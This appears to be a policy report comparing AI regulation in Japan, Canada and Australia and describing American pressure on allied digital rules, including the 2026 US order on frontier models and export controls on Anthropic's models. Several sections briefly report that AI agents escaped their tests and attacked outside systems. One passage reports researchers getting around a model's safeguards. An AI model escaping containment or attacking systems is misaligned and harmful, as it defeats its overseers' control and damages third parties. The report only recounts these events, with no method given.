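The AI Promotion Act sets no penalties of its own. If a company's chatbot revealed customers' medical details, officials could use the Act to ask the company what happened, advise it on how to fix the problem and warn other companies with similar products. If the company ignored them, they could publish its name. Any penalty would come from the law on personal information. Penalties for AI uses that break copyright law or safety regulations would likewise come from those rules.

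Habuka contrasts this with the EU's approach in a later CSIS report, *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. The EU can punish the provider of a high-risk system for failing to follow a required process, such as keeping technical documents, even if nobody has been hurt. In Japan the same processes are recommended but not required, and the authorities decide whether to act based mainly on whether harm has occurred.

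Japan's approach spares careful companies a lot of paperwork. It works reasonably well when the victim notices the harm and an existing law forbids it, but it does much less about hidden discrimination or catastrophic risks.

Publicity is supposed to make up for the lack of fines. FPF argues that being named could deter Japanese companies because they value their reputations so highly. That is plausible for a Japanese bank or carmaker, but less so for an American developer with most of its customers outside Japan. Before the bill passed, Habuka warned that if officials publish what they learn, the public may criticise the companies that cooperated and overlook those that disclosed nothing. He therefore wanted the government to restrict access to sensitive information and use it to spread good practice.

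Voluntary reporting has grown slowly. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023, has a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and invites them to report on how they follow it. In April 2025, 19 organisations published reports, including seven Japanese companies. By December the total was 24, according to One Asia Lawyers. Parliament's committees asked the government to accept these reports in place of new ones where possible, and to avoid demanding too much information from companies.

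Because Japan relies on existing statutes, officials also have to explain how those statutes apply to AI. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to civil liability. The guide distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that people rely on or that replaces them. Courts can depart from it, but it gives victims and companies a common starting point.

### Reversal or continuity

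Habuka has supported both readings. In early 2025 he wrote that Japan, like the United States and the EU, was "hitting the brakes" on AI regulation, and called the interim report a marked departure from the 2024 proposals. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act* likewise says the government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024. Later in 2025, Habuka described Japan's position as "consistent and stable" while other countries changed theirs. White & Case also thought the Act was not a major shift.

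These descriptions conflict less than they seem to because they compare the Act with different things. Documents from the period show where each is right.

| Document | Date | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Party concept paper | February 2024 | Senior politicians wanted binding duties for large models |
| AI Guidelines for Business | April 2024 | Ministries were still issuing voluntary rules |
| Cabinet Office white paper | May 2024 | Officials as well as politicians recommended regulation |
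| Outline of the bill | December 2024 | Competitiveness was already in the first principle |
| Interim report | February 2025 | The study group rejected special rules for large models |
| AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | Japan gained its first AI statute, with no fines |

Japan reversed its plans when it dropped a serious proposal, but its law never changed direction. The most important evidence of the reversal is the May 2024 paper, because it came from the Cabinet Office and not just from a party. Companies had voluntary guidelines before the Act, and afterwards they also had a duty to cooperate. *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, begins its list of the country's AI policies with a set of principles from 2019. The Act made Japanese policy slightly more binding than it had been since then.

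Habuka gives several reasons for the change: AI risks are complex, nobody can yet assess advanced models well, the Liberal Democrats lost their majority in October 2024, and Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's order on AI. The repeal came too late to explain the study group's draft, which was already out for public comment in January 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill also predated the repeal. Officials could have anticipated the repeal after Trump's election in November, but the loss of the majority is a simpler explanation, because a minority government would have struggled to pass a contested law.

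The study group deliberated from July to December 2024, and Habuka criticised it for doing so behind closed doors. Fuller records of those discussions would be the best evidence of its motives. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether members feared for Japan's competitiveness, doubted that tests of large models would work, or thought a stricter bill would fail.

### The plan and guidelines of December 2025

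On 19 December 2025 the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines that the Act required. They set no fixed standard of safety, but ask each organisation to decide what is appropriate for its own use of AI. One Asia Lawyers lists five things that companies should work on:

- overseeing AI throughout its life, with senior managers involved
- explaining where training data came from and what a system cannot do
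- preventing criminal misuse, and developing ways to mark AI-made content
- planning how to recover from failures
- consulting the people whose data they use, and considering how to pay them

These guidelines cover some of the same subjects as the AI Act's high-risk rules, but companies are not legally required to follow them. A draft code on intellectual property, published a week later, puts more pressure on generative AI companies by asking them to state publicly that they follow its principles or explain why they don't. The government had still not finished the code by August 2026.

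The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December. In the draft put to the headquarters, the subtitle was about reviving Japan through "trustworthy AI", and the opening chapter repeated the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The plan's four parts cover using AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it.

The government's draft budget for 2026 allots ¥502.7 billion to the four, according to White & Case. Development gets ¥455.9 billion, about 91%, and governance gets ¥1.1 billion, about 0.2%. The ratio exaggerates the difference in priority, because training a model costs far more than writing guidelines or testing someone else's model. Still, ¥1.1 billion would not pay for many evaluators of frontier models.

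### The response to the dangers of 2026

The government rewrote the plan after six months. The draft it published on 19 June 2026 took into account powerful new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The cabinet approved the final version on 14 July, before companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped their tests and attacked outside systems.

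*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the aim of being the most AI-friendly country. It admits that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. But it treats risk much more seriously than a plan devoted only to growth would. It commits the government to:

- carrying out its Article 16 studies faster
- reviewing its rules continuously, including the AI Promotion Act itself
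- using frontier models to find flaws in important government systems, as part of a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield

In the plan, the government also promises to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute "fundamentally". According to Habuka, the institute had chosen in July 2025 to concentrate on health care and robotics. Under the new plan, it is to hire more technical staff, assess frontier models for threats to national security, and collect and share information about incidents. Its findings are also meant to lead to changes in ministries' rules, which would give its tests some influence even though it cannot give companies orders.

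One Asia Lawyers sees the promised review as a sign that stricter rules may follow, and calls the Act a bridgehead for them. The committees that examined the bill in 2025 had told the government to consider regulation, in proportion to the risk, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. An AI agent that attacks a company without being told to is a strong candidate for such a danger. But a review could also loosen the rules, and the same plan says that Japan must redesign regulation so that organisations can rebuild their work around AI. The Liberal Democrats had proposed penalties in 2024, but in their *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) they wanted to move from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust".

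After the incidents became public, Japan mostly responded with cyber defence and diplomacy. On 8 and 9 October its AI Safety Institute held a first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. About 30 people attended, and the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). On 20 October Japan joined a G7 digital ministers' meeting on AI security, where the chair's statement raised the possibility of a high-level expert group on frontier AI (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*). The government also planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software flaws (iTnews, *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*). By early December, the government does not appear to have proposed binding duties for developers.

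Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined a meeting in France online on 9 November. She called cyberattacks and loss of control over AI new security challenges, said that countries had to deal with them together, and repeated Japan's wish to host an AI summit soon (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). But she did not sign the closing document, according to Ziegler (*Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026).

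That document, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), asks for progress on incident reporting, risk management and verification, and cites Japan's own Hiroshima process as groundwork. Because it is a declaration, a preference for soft law does not explain Takaichi's decision very well. She may have objected to its call for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which could have added to pressure for a stricter law at home. In February 2025 Japan had signed the Paris summit's statement, which contained much less about safety.

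## Canada's abandoned AI bill and its move to adoption

Canada's AI bill included criminal penalties, unlike the AI law Japan passed, which has no fines. The bill lapsed in January 2025 because the parliamentary session ended, and a new government decided in stages not to revive it. Canada's national strategy of June 2026 focuses on AI adoption and leaves most regulation to privacy and online safety laws.

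### What AIDA would have required

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law for companies. AIDA would have required firms that developed or deployed "high-impact" AI systems to identify and reduce the systems' risks. It would also have made it an offence to use or make available a system likely to cause serious harm, according to the law firm Blakes. BLG (2022), another law firm, adds that the bill would have set criminal penalties for obtaining data unlawfully to develop AI, and let the minister publish information about systems that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

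The bill would have created an AI and Data Commissioner to help the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry enforce the law, but the Minister's department also promoted the AI industry.

The bill left "high-impact" undefined. MPs still approved it at second reading, the vote on a bill's principle, on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. That November the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee studying it a set of amendments, which his department, ISED (2023), published with a guide. They listed seven classes of high-impact use:

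- hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- deciding who gets a service, at what price and in what order
- identifying people from biometric data, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which Canada already regulated
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

Ministers could have changed this list later by regulation. The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems. As in the EU's AI Act, the duties would have applied only once a company put a system on the market or into use.

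### Objections from business and rights groups

Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues* that businesses complained AIDA was too vague and would stifle innovation, while digital rights advocates wanted stronger enforcement and more consultation. Champagne's list addressed much of the complaint about vagueness, but it came 17 months after the bill, so MPs had to study what was in many respects a new law.

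Figures from public records support the complaint about consultation. Andrew Clement, a retired University of Toronto computer scientist, found that the government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. Businesses and industry groups therefore made up about 85% of the total. These counts don't show whose advice ministers took, and the companies evidently did not like the bill.

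AIDA would also not have covered the government's own use of AI. A company selling software to the police would have had to manage its risks, but the police would have had no duties under the Act when using it. Champagne's department replied that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms already bound public bodies, and that federal institutions had to follow a separate directive on automated decisions.

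Champagne told the committee that without the bill, regulatory uncertainty would make Canada unattractive to investors and Canadians would have difficulty trusting AI.

### How the bill lapsed and why it stayed dead

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the parliamentary session ended. The AI bill lapsed along with all other unfinished government bills. This was two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office and five weeks before JD Vance's speech in Paris, so neither event can explain the lapse. The bill's own troubles did contribute. It had spent 20 months in committee since its second reading, and a bill with more support might have become law by then.

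Mark Carney became prime minister in March and won an election in April. His government could have reintroduced the bill. No single announcement ruled that out, but Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed in May as Canada's first AI minister, moved away from the bill over several months.

| Date | Position on the old bill |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | It was "not gone", but the government had to re-examine it |
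| 23 June 2025 | AIDA would not return whole, though parts of it might |
| December 2025 | The privacy half of C-27 would return, but not the wide-ranging AI rules |
| 4 June 2026 | The national strategy contained no plan for a general AI law |

Trudeau's government lost the bill, and Carney's chose to do without it. Only Carney's decision is evidence of a turn from safety to growth.

### Solomon's case against "over-indexing"

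In his first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", or giving them too much weight, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He gave three reasons.

One was productivity. Solomon said that AI adoption could raise Canada's GDP by up to 8% and that laws that held back innovation could cause a "terrible productivity loss". BetaKit compared his figure with a study of 7,000 workplaces that found only limited gains from chatbots. A year later, the government's strategy put the gain at 3% of GDP, "nearly $200 billion". Canada's economy produces a little over C$3 trillion a year, so 3% is about C$100 billion. The $200 billion figure matches 3% only if it adds up several years of gains.

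Another reason was the fear that other states would "leapfrog ahead of us on a competitive advantage". Solomon said this at a technology conference in Paris, where he was arguing that Canada and Europe should work together, though people often read it as a plea for deregulation. He added that he also feared AI development without ethics or values.

Solomon's third argument was that Canada should not regulate alone. He said the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, and that regulating without them would be a "waste of time". That is a fair objection to rules for frontier models built abroad, but AIDA's seven classes mostly concerned harm within Canada, such as unfair hiring. The EU and South Korea had also already passed AI laws, so Canada would not have been alone. Solomon's argument is stronger if "alone" means out of step with the United States, where Canadian companies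 do most of their foreign business.

He still supported some regulation. On 23 June he told technology executives in Toronto that "we can't have no regulation and have the Wild West", citing the need for public trust and to protect people's data. He promised a new framework, including rules on copyright, but warned that payment for creators would be tricky, pointing to Ottawa's trouble with its law on payments to news publishers and its digital services tax. The government withdrew the tax within a week of his remarks.

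In December Solomon described Canada's position as a "sweet spot" between over-regulation in the EU and the approach of the United States and China, according to paNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had doubted that such a position existed and thought Canada would have to pick a side. In *Solomon's Choice*, he argued that following Europe risked losing companies and capital to the United States, while following the United States risked real harm with no effective response.

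### "AI for All"

The government published its strategy on 4 June 2026. It included more than C$2 billion of spending, some of which ministers had already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The money is for programmes to spread AI through companies and public services and to teach people to use it.

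The main target of the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. Its starting point is 12%, the share that used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 14.5% planned to do so a year later. Reaching 60% from there would take an increase of almost six percentage points a year, more than twice what businesses were planning.

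Canada's low AI adoption is hard to reconcile with the argument that regulation makes countries less competitive. It has never had a general AI law, yet only about 8% of its small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France, both covered by the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act's requirements had not yet taken effect, so the comparison doesn't show that rules help. But AI regulation can hardly have held Canadian firms back, except through uncertainty about what Parliament might pass.

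The government gave a different diagnosis. It cited a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on training and literacy, and it called low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints". This is close to Champagne's reasoning in 2023, and to the British case for binding rules in 2024. Carney's government agreed that adoption needs trust but chose other ways to build it:

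- a new privacy law and a new online safety law
- C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute
- a voluntary "Canada Trusted AI" certificate for products
- money for technical standards, and work on marking AI-generated content

The strategy also promises a "safety-first approach grounded in law", but it is not a safety-first policy because it would not require frontier developers to pass a test before release.

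### Two bills in place of one

The government introduced both promised laws within two weeks. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* covers AI chatbots as well as social media. It would require chatbot services to protect children, reduce the risk that a chatbot gives users harmful content or behaves harmfully, have emergency measures for users in crisis, and publish plans showing how they comply.

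Bill C-36 would replace the privacy law for companies. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the bill contains no separate AI statute but does address automated decisions. In its background paper on the bill, the Government of Canada (2026) promised binding orders, more openness about automated decision systems, and fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for the worst offences.

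Together the two bills would cover some of what AIDA covered, and one danger more directly.

| Case | AIDA, as amended in 2023 | The 2026 bills |
|---|---|---|
| A program ranks job applicants unfairly | The company must look for and reduce the bias | More openness about automated decisions, but no announced duty to test for bias |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | Covered indirectly, through duties on general-purpose systems | Covered directly by C-34 |
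| A company sells risk-scoring software to the police | The company must manage its risks | No specific duty announced |
| A frontier model could help an attacker | Duties on general-purpose systems, once on the market | No specific duty announced |

A single regulator would enforce both laws and take over the Privacy Commissioner's work on companies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada welcomed the stronger powers and the compulsory privacy assessments. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* that Solomon promised in September 2026 "a regulator with teeth" that could impose billions of dollars in fines. The maximum fine of 5% of worldwide revenue would reach C$1 billion only for companies with sales of at least C$20 billion, so his promise was a warning to the largest technology companies.

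By early December neither bill was law. The heritage committee had one day of public testimony on C-34 left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the debate was about banning social media accounts for under-16s and how to define hate speech, and little of it was about AI. Geist (2026) objected in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the government had left dozens of key questions to later regulations, much as AIDA had left "high-impact" undefined.

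### What critics wanted instead

Geist's *AI for All, Details to Follow* called the government's main decision, to scrap an EU-style act, justifiable because few countries had copied the EU and the EU itself was struggling to put its law into practice. But he could not understand why there were no transparency rules. He wanted companies to disclose where they use AI and which works they train it on, duties that cost far less than a full system of risk management. He also argued that more money for the AI Safety Institute could not solve the problems of automated hiring or police use of AI.

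Conservatives and independent experts complained that the strategy was "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Critics had earlier accused the task force that advised Solomon of being weighted towards industry, a charge AIDA had also faced.

Industry was divided, however. An investment director at Scale AI, a federally funded industry group, said the shift from regulation to adoption was exactly what Canadian AI needed. Mike Murchison, head of the Canadian AI company Ada, wanted the government to bring back C-27, with new provisions to widen access to AI alongside the regulation of risk.

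The government's best reply is that AIDA tried to do too much and produced nothing. Narrower bills aimed at harms that people recognise, such as a chatbot that endangers a child, may become law sooner, and Solomon had said from the start that rules would come in steps. This reasonably explains why chatbots and privacy came first, but not why the government has announced no step for hiring or police software. Carney's government also has a majority, so it could not blame a lack of votes in Parliament for failing to take that step.

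### The search for international rules

Solomon had refused to regulate alone, so he needed other countries to act with him. At the end of 2025, Paul Samson, who heads a Canadian think tank on international governance, said Canada was "a little bit shy" about leading on AI because of Trump and big American technology companies. Foreign officials had told Samson privately that they wanted Canada to do more.

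Canada began to speak more openly about AI safety in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had escaped tests and attacked outside systems. In September, after Carney had spoken to other leaders, Solomon met his foreign counterparts and said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). By 3 December, Carney and Solomon were promoting a "global technology stability board", which Solomon called urgent, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*.

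The new board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The Financial Stability Board sets standards for banks and markets but cannot enforce them, so each member must write them into its own law. If the new board worked the same way, Canada would need something like the general-purpose part of AIDA to carry out its decisions.

### Australia's similar choice

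In late 2025 Australia made much the same choice as Canada. Its government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. On 25 November 2025 ministers announced an AI Safety Institute. A week later, in their National AI Plan, they set the guardrails aside, said they would rely on existing laws and regulators, and gave the institute A$29.9 million.

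| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What the government dropped | A bill already in committee | A proposal in a consultation paper |
| How it ended | It lapsed, and a new government did not revive it | Ministers set it aside |
| When the safety institute began | November 2024, while the bill was alive | Early 2026, after the guardrails were dropped |
| New rules for online platforms | Proposed minimum age of 16 for social media | Minimum age of 16 since December 2025 |

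Australia more clearly chose an institute over binding rules, because the same government that proposed the guardrails set them aside after winning re-election in May 2025. Canada still expected to pass an AI law when it founded its institute. Both governments were willing to impose rules on foreign technology companies to protect children, so their restraint on AI did not reflect a general reluctance to regulate.

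Canada and Australia have safety institutes, as do Britain, Japan and South Korea, but they differ from the EU and South Korea in having no general AI law that lets officials act on what the institutes find. Britain is in nearly the same position, although its ministers have kept the option of a law open. Having an institute without such a law makes sense while a government is unsure what to require, because testing can show which rules are worth having. It is also cheap, as Canada's C$50 million is less than 2.5% of the spending in its strategy.

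But the institute relies on others to act on its findings. If Canadian scientists found that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid, they could warn the developer and the electricity companies, but neither C-34 nor C-36 appears to let anyone delay the model's release.

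## American pressure on allied rules

In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on technology companies two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. This was the clearest case of an ally giving way to American pressure on a digital rule, but the tax had nothing to do with AI safety. Most of the public demands the United States made that year also concerned taxes, competition or online content. In 2026 the United States began to control access to frontier models, and its allies lost access to two of the newest ones for almost three weeks.

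### Persuasion, coercion and anticipation

Persuasion means an ally changes a rule because it accepts an American argument. The evidence would be a change that follows the argument closely, is made without the threat of a penalty, and stays in place after the United States loses interest. Coercion means an ally changes a rule to avoid a penalty or keep a benefit. It is usually easier to identify, because officials defend a rule, hear a threat and drop the rule soon afterwards.

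Anticipation means that an ally changes course before anyone asks, because it expects trouble otherwise. This is the hardest to prove, because a government that changed its mind for its own reasons would look the same from outside. The best evidence would be internal papers or officials' own accounts showing that they had Washington in mind. Labour sources gave the Guardian evidence of this kind in February 2025, although anonymously, when they said ministers had delayed Britain's AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration.

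### The memorandum of February 2025

Ten days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum that backed American complaints about foreign technology rules with the threat of tariffs. The memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (White House, 2025), targeted governments whose taxes, fines or regulations discriminated against American companies or burdened them disproportionately.

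The main targets were digital services taxes, which take a share of the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users. Trump told his trade representative to decide whether to reopen investigations into the taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, and whether to bring a formal trade complaint against Canada's. He also ordered an inquiry into whether EU or British rules made American companies moderate content in ways that undermined free speech.

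The memorandum does not mention AI, but its wording is broad enough to cover AI rules. Officials were to consider any foreign regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, and any measure that could endanger their intellectual property. A law requiring developers to hand over models for testing might meet either description. An ally drafting such a law therefore had some reason to fear tariffs, although Trump had not threatened tariffs over AI.

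### The letter against the EU's code of practice

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent a formal letter about the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models to the European Commission and several European governments. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the letter called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the AI Act's entire phased rollout until it had addressed American concerns. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a fallback request for a more flexible and less prescriptive code that stayed closer to the Act and better protected trade secrets.

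The letter consisted mostly of argument, and press accounts of it do not mention a threat. But Washington had announced new tariffs on EU goods earlier that month, so the Commission could hardly treat the letter as friendly advice. The mission objected that several parts of the code were not in the AI Act, and it appealed to the Commission's new interest in innovation (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). A leading AI scientist thought the code's drafters should take the letter as helpful suggestions, according to MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

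The EU refused the main request. The Commission said it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. In early July the Commission was still considering delaying the code's implementation until the end of the year, IAPP reported, but the legal duties began on schedule. The Commission had missed its 2 May deadline for the code. Haeck links this to American lobbying, but in Kroet's (2025) *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an AI Office official said that participants had asked for more time.

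The drafters softened the text. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* describes the final version as closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. But the softening began before the letter arrived, when the drafters removed large-scale discrimination in March from the list of risks that companies must manage. The MEP Brando Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker draft. If he was right, the drafters were anticipating American pressure. They could also have been responding to ordinary lobbying, because Google, Meta and their trade associations had spent months complaining that the code went further than the Act.

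### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's tax would have taken 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments, covering the years since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. François-Philippe Champagne, by then finance minister, said earlier in June that the tax would go ahead. Trump ended trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and on 29 June Champagne announced that Canada would rescind it.

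The Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) states that Canada dropped the tax to support the negotiations. Canada had always preferred an international agreement on taxing technology companies, but none existed by 29 June, when it announced the decision, so that preference cannot explain the timing. The analyst Béland told Fortune (2025) that Trump had forced Prime Minister Mark Carney to do "exactly what big tech wanted".

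Canada got little in return for dropping its digital tax. The two leaders resumed talks but missed their goal of a deal by 21 July, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35%. DW's *Canada axes digital tax to ease Trump trade tensions* (2025) raised the possibility that Trump would target other countries' technology taxes next.

The tax dispute also affected how Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, talked about AI rules. In his warning about paying creators, he applied a lesson from the dispute to AI policy without any American demand about AI.

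### Trade deals and threats from August to December 2025

The United States pressed the EU, South Korea and Britain in the second half of the year, sometimes through digital clauses in trade deals and sometimes through public threats.

| American action | Demand and rules concerned | Threat or lever | What the ally did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement with the EU, 21 August | Remove "unjustified digital trade barriers", including any fees that telecoms firms might charge platforms for traffic | Tariffs, which the deal capped at 15% for most EU goods | Ruled out the fees, but conceded nothing on its competition and online content laws |
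| Trump's post, 25 August | Remove digital taxes and rules on online services and markets | More tariffs, and limits on exports of American technology and chips | Refused, and fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case 11 days later |
| Joint fact sheet with South Korea, 14 November | No discrimination against American firms in platform rules or network fees, and easier transfer of map and other data abroad | Higher tariffs without a deal | Agreed |
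| Suspension of the US-UK technology deal, December | Progress on trade, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards, according to press reports | Loss of cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power | Did not give up the tax in response |
| Threat against European service companies, 16 December | Stop lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives against American service companies | Fees and restrictions on European firms | Defended its rules |
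| Visa bans on five Europeans, 23 December | Stop pressing American platforms to remove content | Exclusion from the United States | Condemned the bans and kept the law |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) predicted in June that American and EU negotiators would discuss the gap between their AI rules as they tried to avoid higher tariffs. Their joint statement does not mention the AI Act, but it records that the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

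Four days later Trump warned of tariffs on countries whose rules "harm or discriminate against American technology". The Express Tribune later quoted these words in a report on the planned delay to the AI Act. Trump also threatened to limit exports, which matters for the access argument because the threat to withhold technology came from the American government rather than a developer.

South Korea's promise could in principle cover chatbots, because it concerns all "digital services". But the fact sheet does not mention the AI Basic Act, which took effect ten weeks later. The science ministry proposed the Act's grace period for fines in September, two months before the fact sheet, while trade talks were still going on. The ministry may have been anticipating American pressure, but the dates are equally consistent with its own explanation that companies needed time to prepare.

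The British deal, signed in September, covered AI safety by providing for cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart. The United States suspended the deal over tax and food, not over anything AISI had done. The two institutes kept working together despite the suspension and published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July 2026.

In December, after the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative listed European companies that could face retaliation, including the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four people who run organisations campaigning against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. Breton had also overseen the AI Act in its early years, but American officials complained about his role in the Digital Services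 Act.

### How much of the pressure concerned AI safety

Washington's public demands were mainly about taxes, competition and online content. Only the letter on the code of practice targeted rules on AI safety, and it was one of the few demands with no reported penalty attached. Officials may have said more in private. According to Haeck, the administration opposed the EU's AI rules less publicly than the social media and competition laws, but strongly behind the scenes. From June 2025, the American AI institute also had an official duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

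Allies mostly gave up measures they had not yet put into practice. Canada had not collected its digital services tax, the EU had not adopted network fees, and South Korea's parliament was still debating rules for platforms. Governments usually refused when the United States attacked laws that were already operating, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or Britain's digital services tax. Most AI safety rules were not yet operating in 2025. Dropping a bill or delaying a duty that nobody yet had to follow would have been an easy way to avoid a quarrel, even without a request from Washington.

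### The order of June 2026

The arrival of models that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human changed American policy. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by promising not to stifle AI with burdensome regulation, and then sets up a process for examining models before release:

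1. Agencies develop a classified test of what a model can do in cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

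The government's 30 days come before selected outside organisations see the model, and so before its public launch. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying had cut the period from 90 days.

Many observers doubted that the process was voluntary in practice. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request when it introduced the model on 26 June, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order had created a de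 facto licensing system. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic, from two versions of a model the company had released on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected organisations defending against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both off for everyone.

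The government imposed the ban because Amazon researchers reported that they had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government's caution is understandable, because officials could not know at first how much the technique would make possible, and a criminal could have used it while they were finding out. But a ban based on nationality was poorly suited to the danger, because on paper it cut off a British hospital's security team while leaving an American criminal with access.

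Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5.

The legal basis was also weak. Users reach these models over the internet, and companies do not ship them abroad like ordinary exports. As the Harvard Law Review notes, the Biden administration had written a rule that would have put the models' weights on the export control list, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

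### What the change meant for allies

The ban treated allies alike, whatever their AI laws. It applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Britain had no law on frontier AI and had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. When its government asked for an exemption, a source close to Trump gave it "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU had the strictest AI law of any ally. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but the EU lost that offer within days.

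Britain's lighter regulation did not protect it from the ban, and the EU had received an offer despite regulating more. This weakens the access argument but does not refute it, because the ban was a single hurried decision about security. Washington might well favour friendly regulators when it has more time to choose trusted partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes access to models as a new instrument of American influence and notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw that access again. An ally therefore has to consider what the American government will permit as well as what a developer will tolerate.

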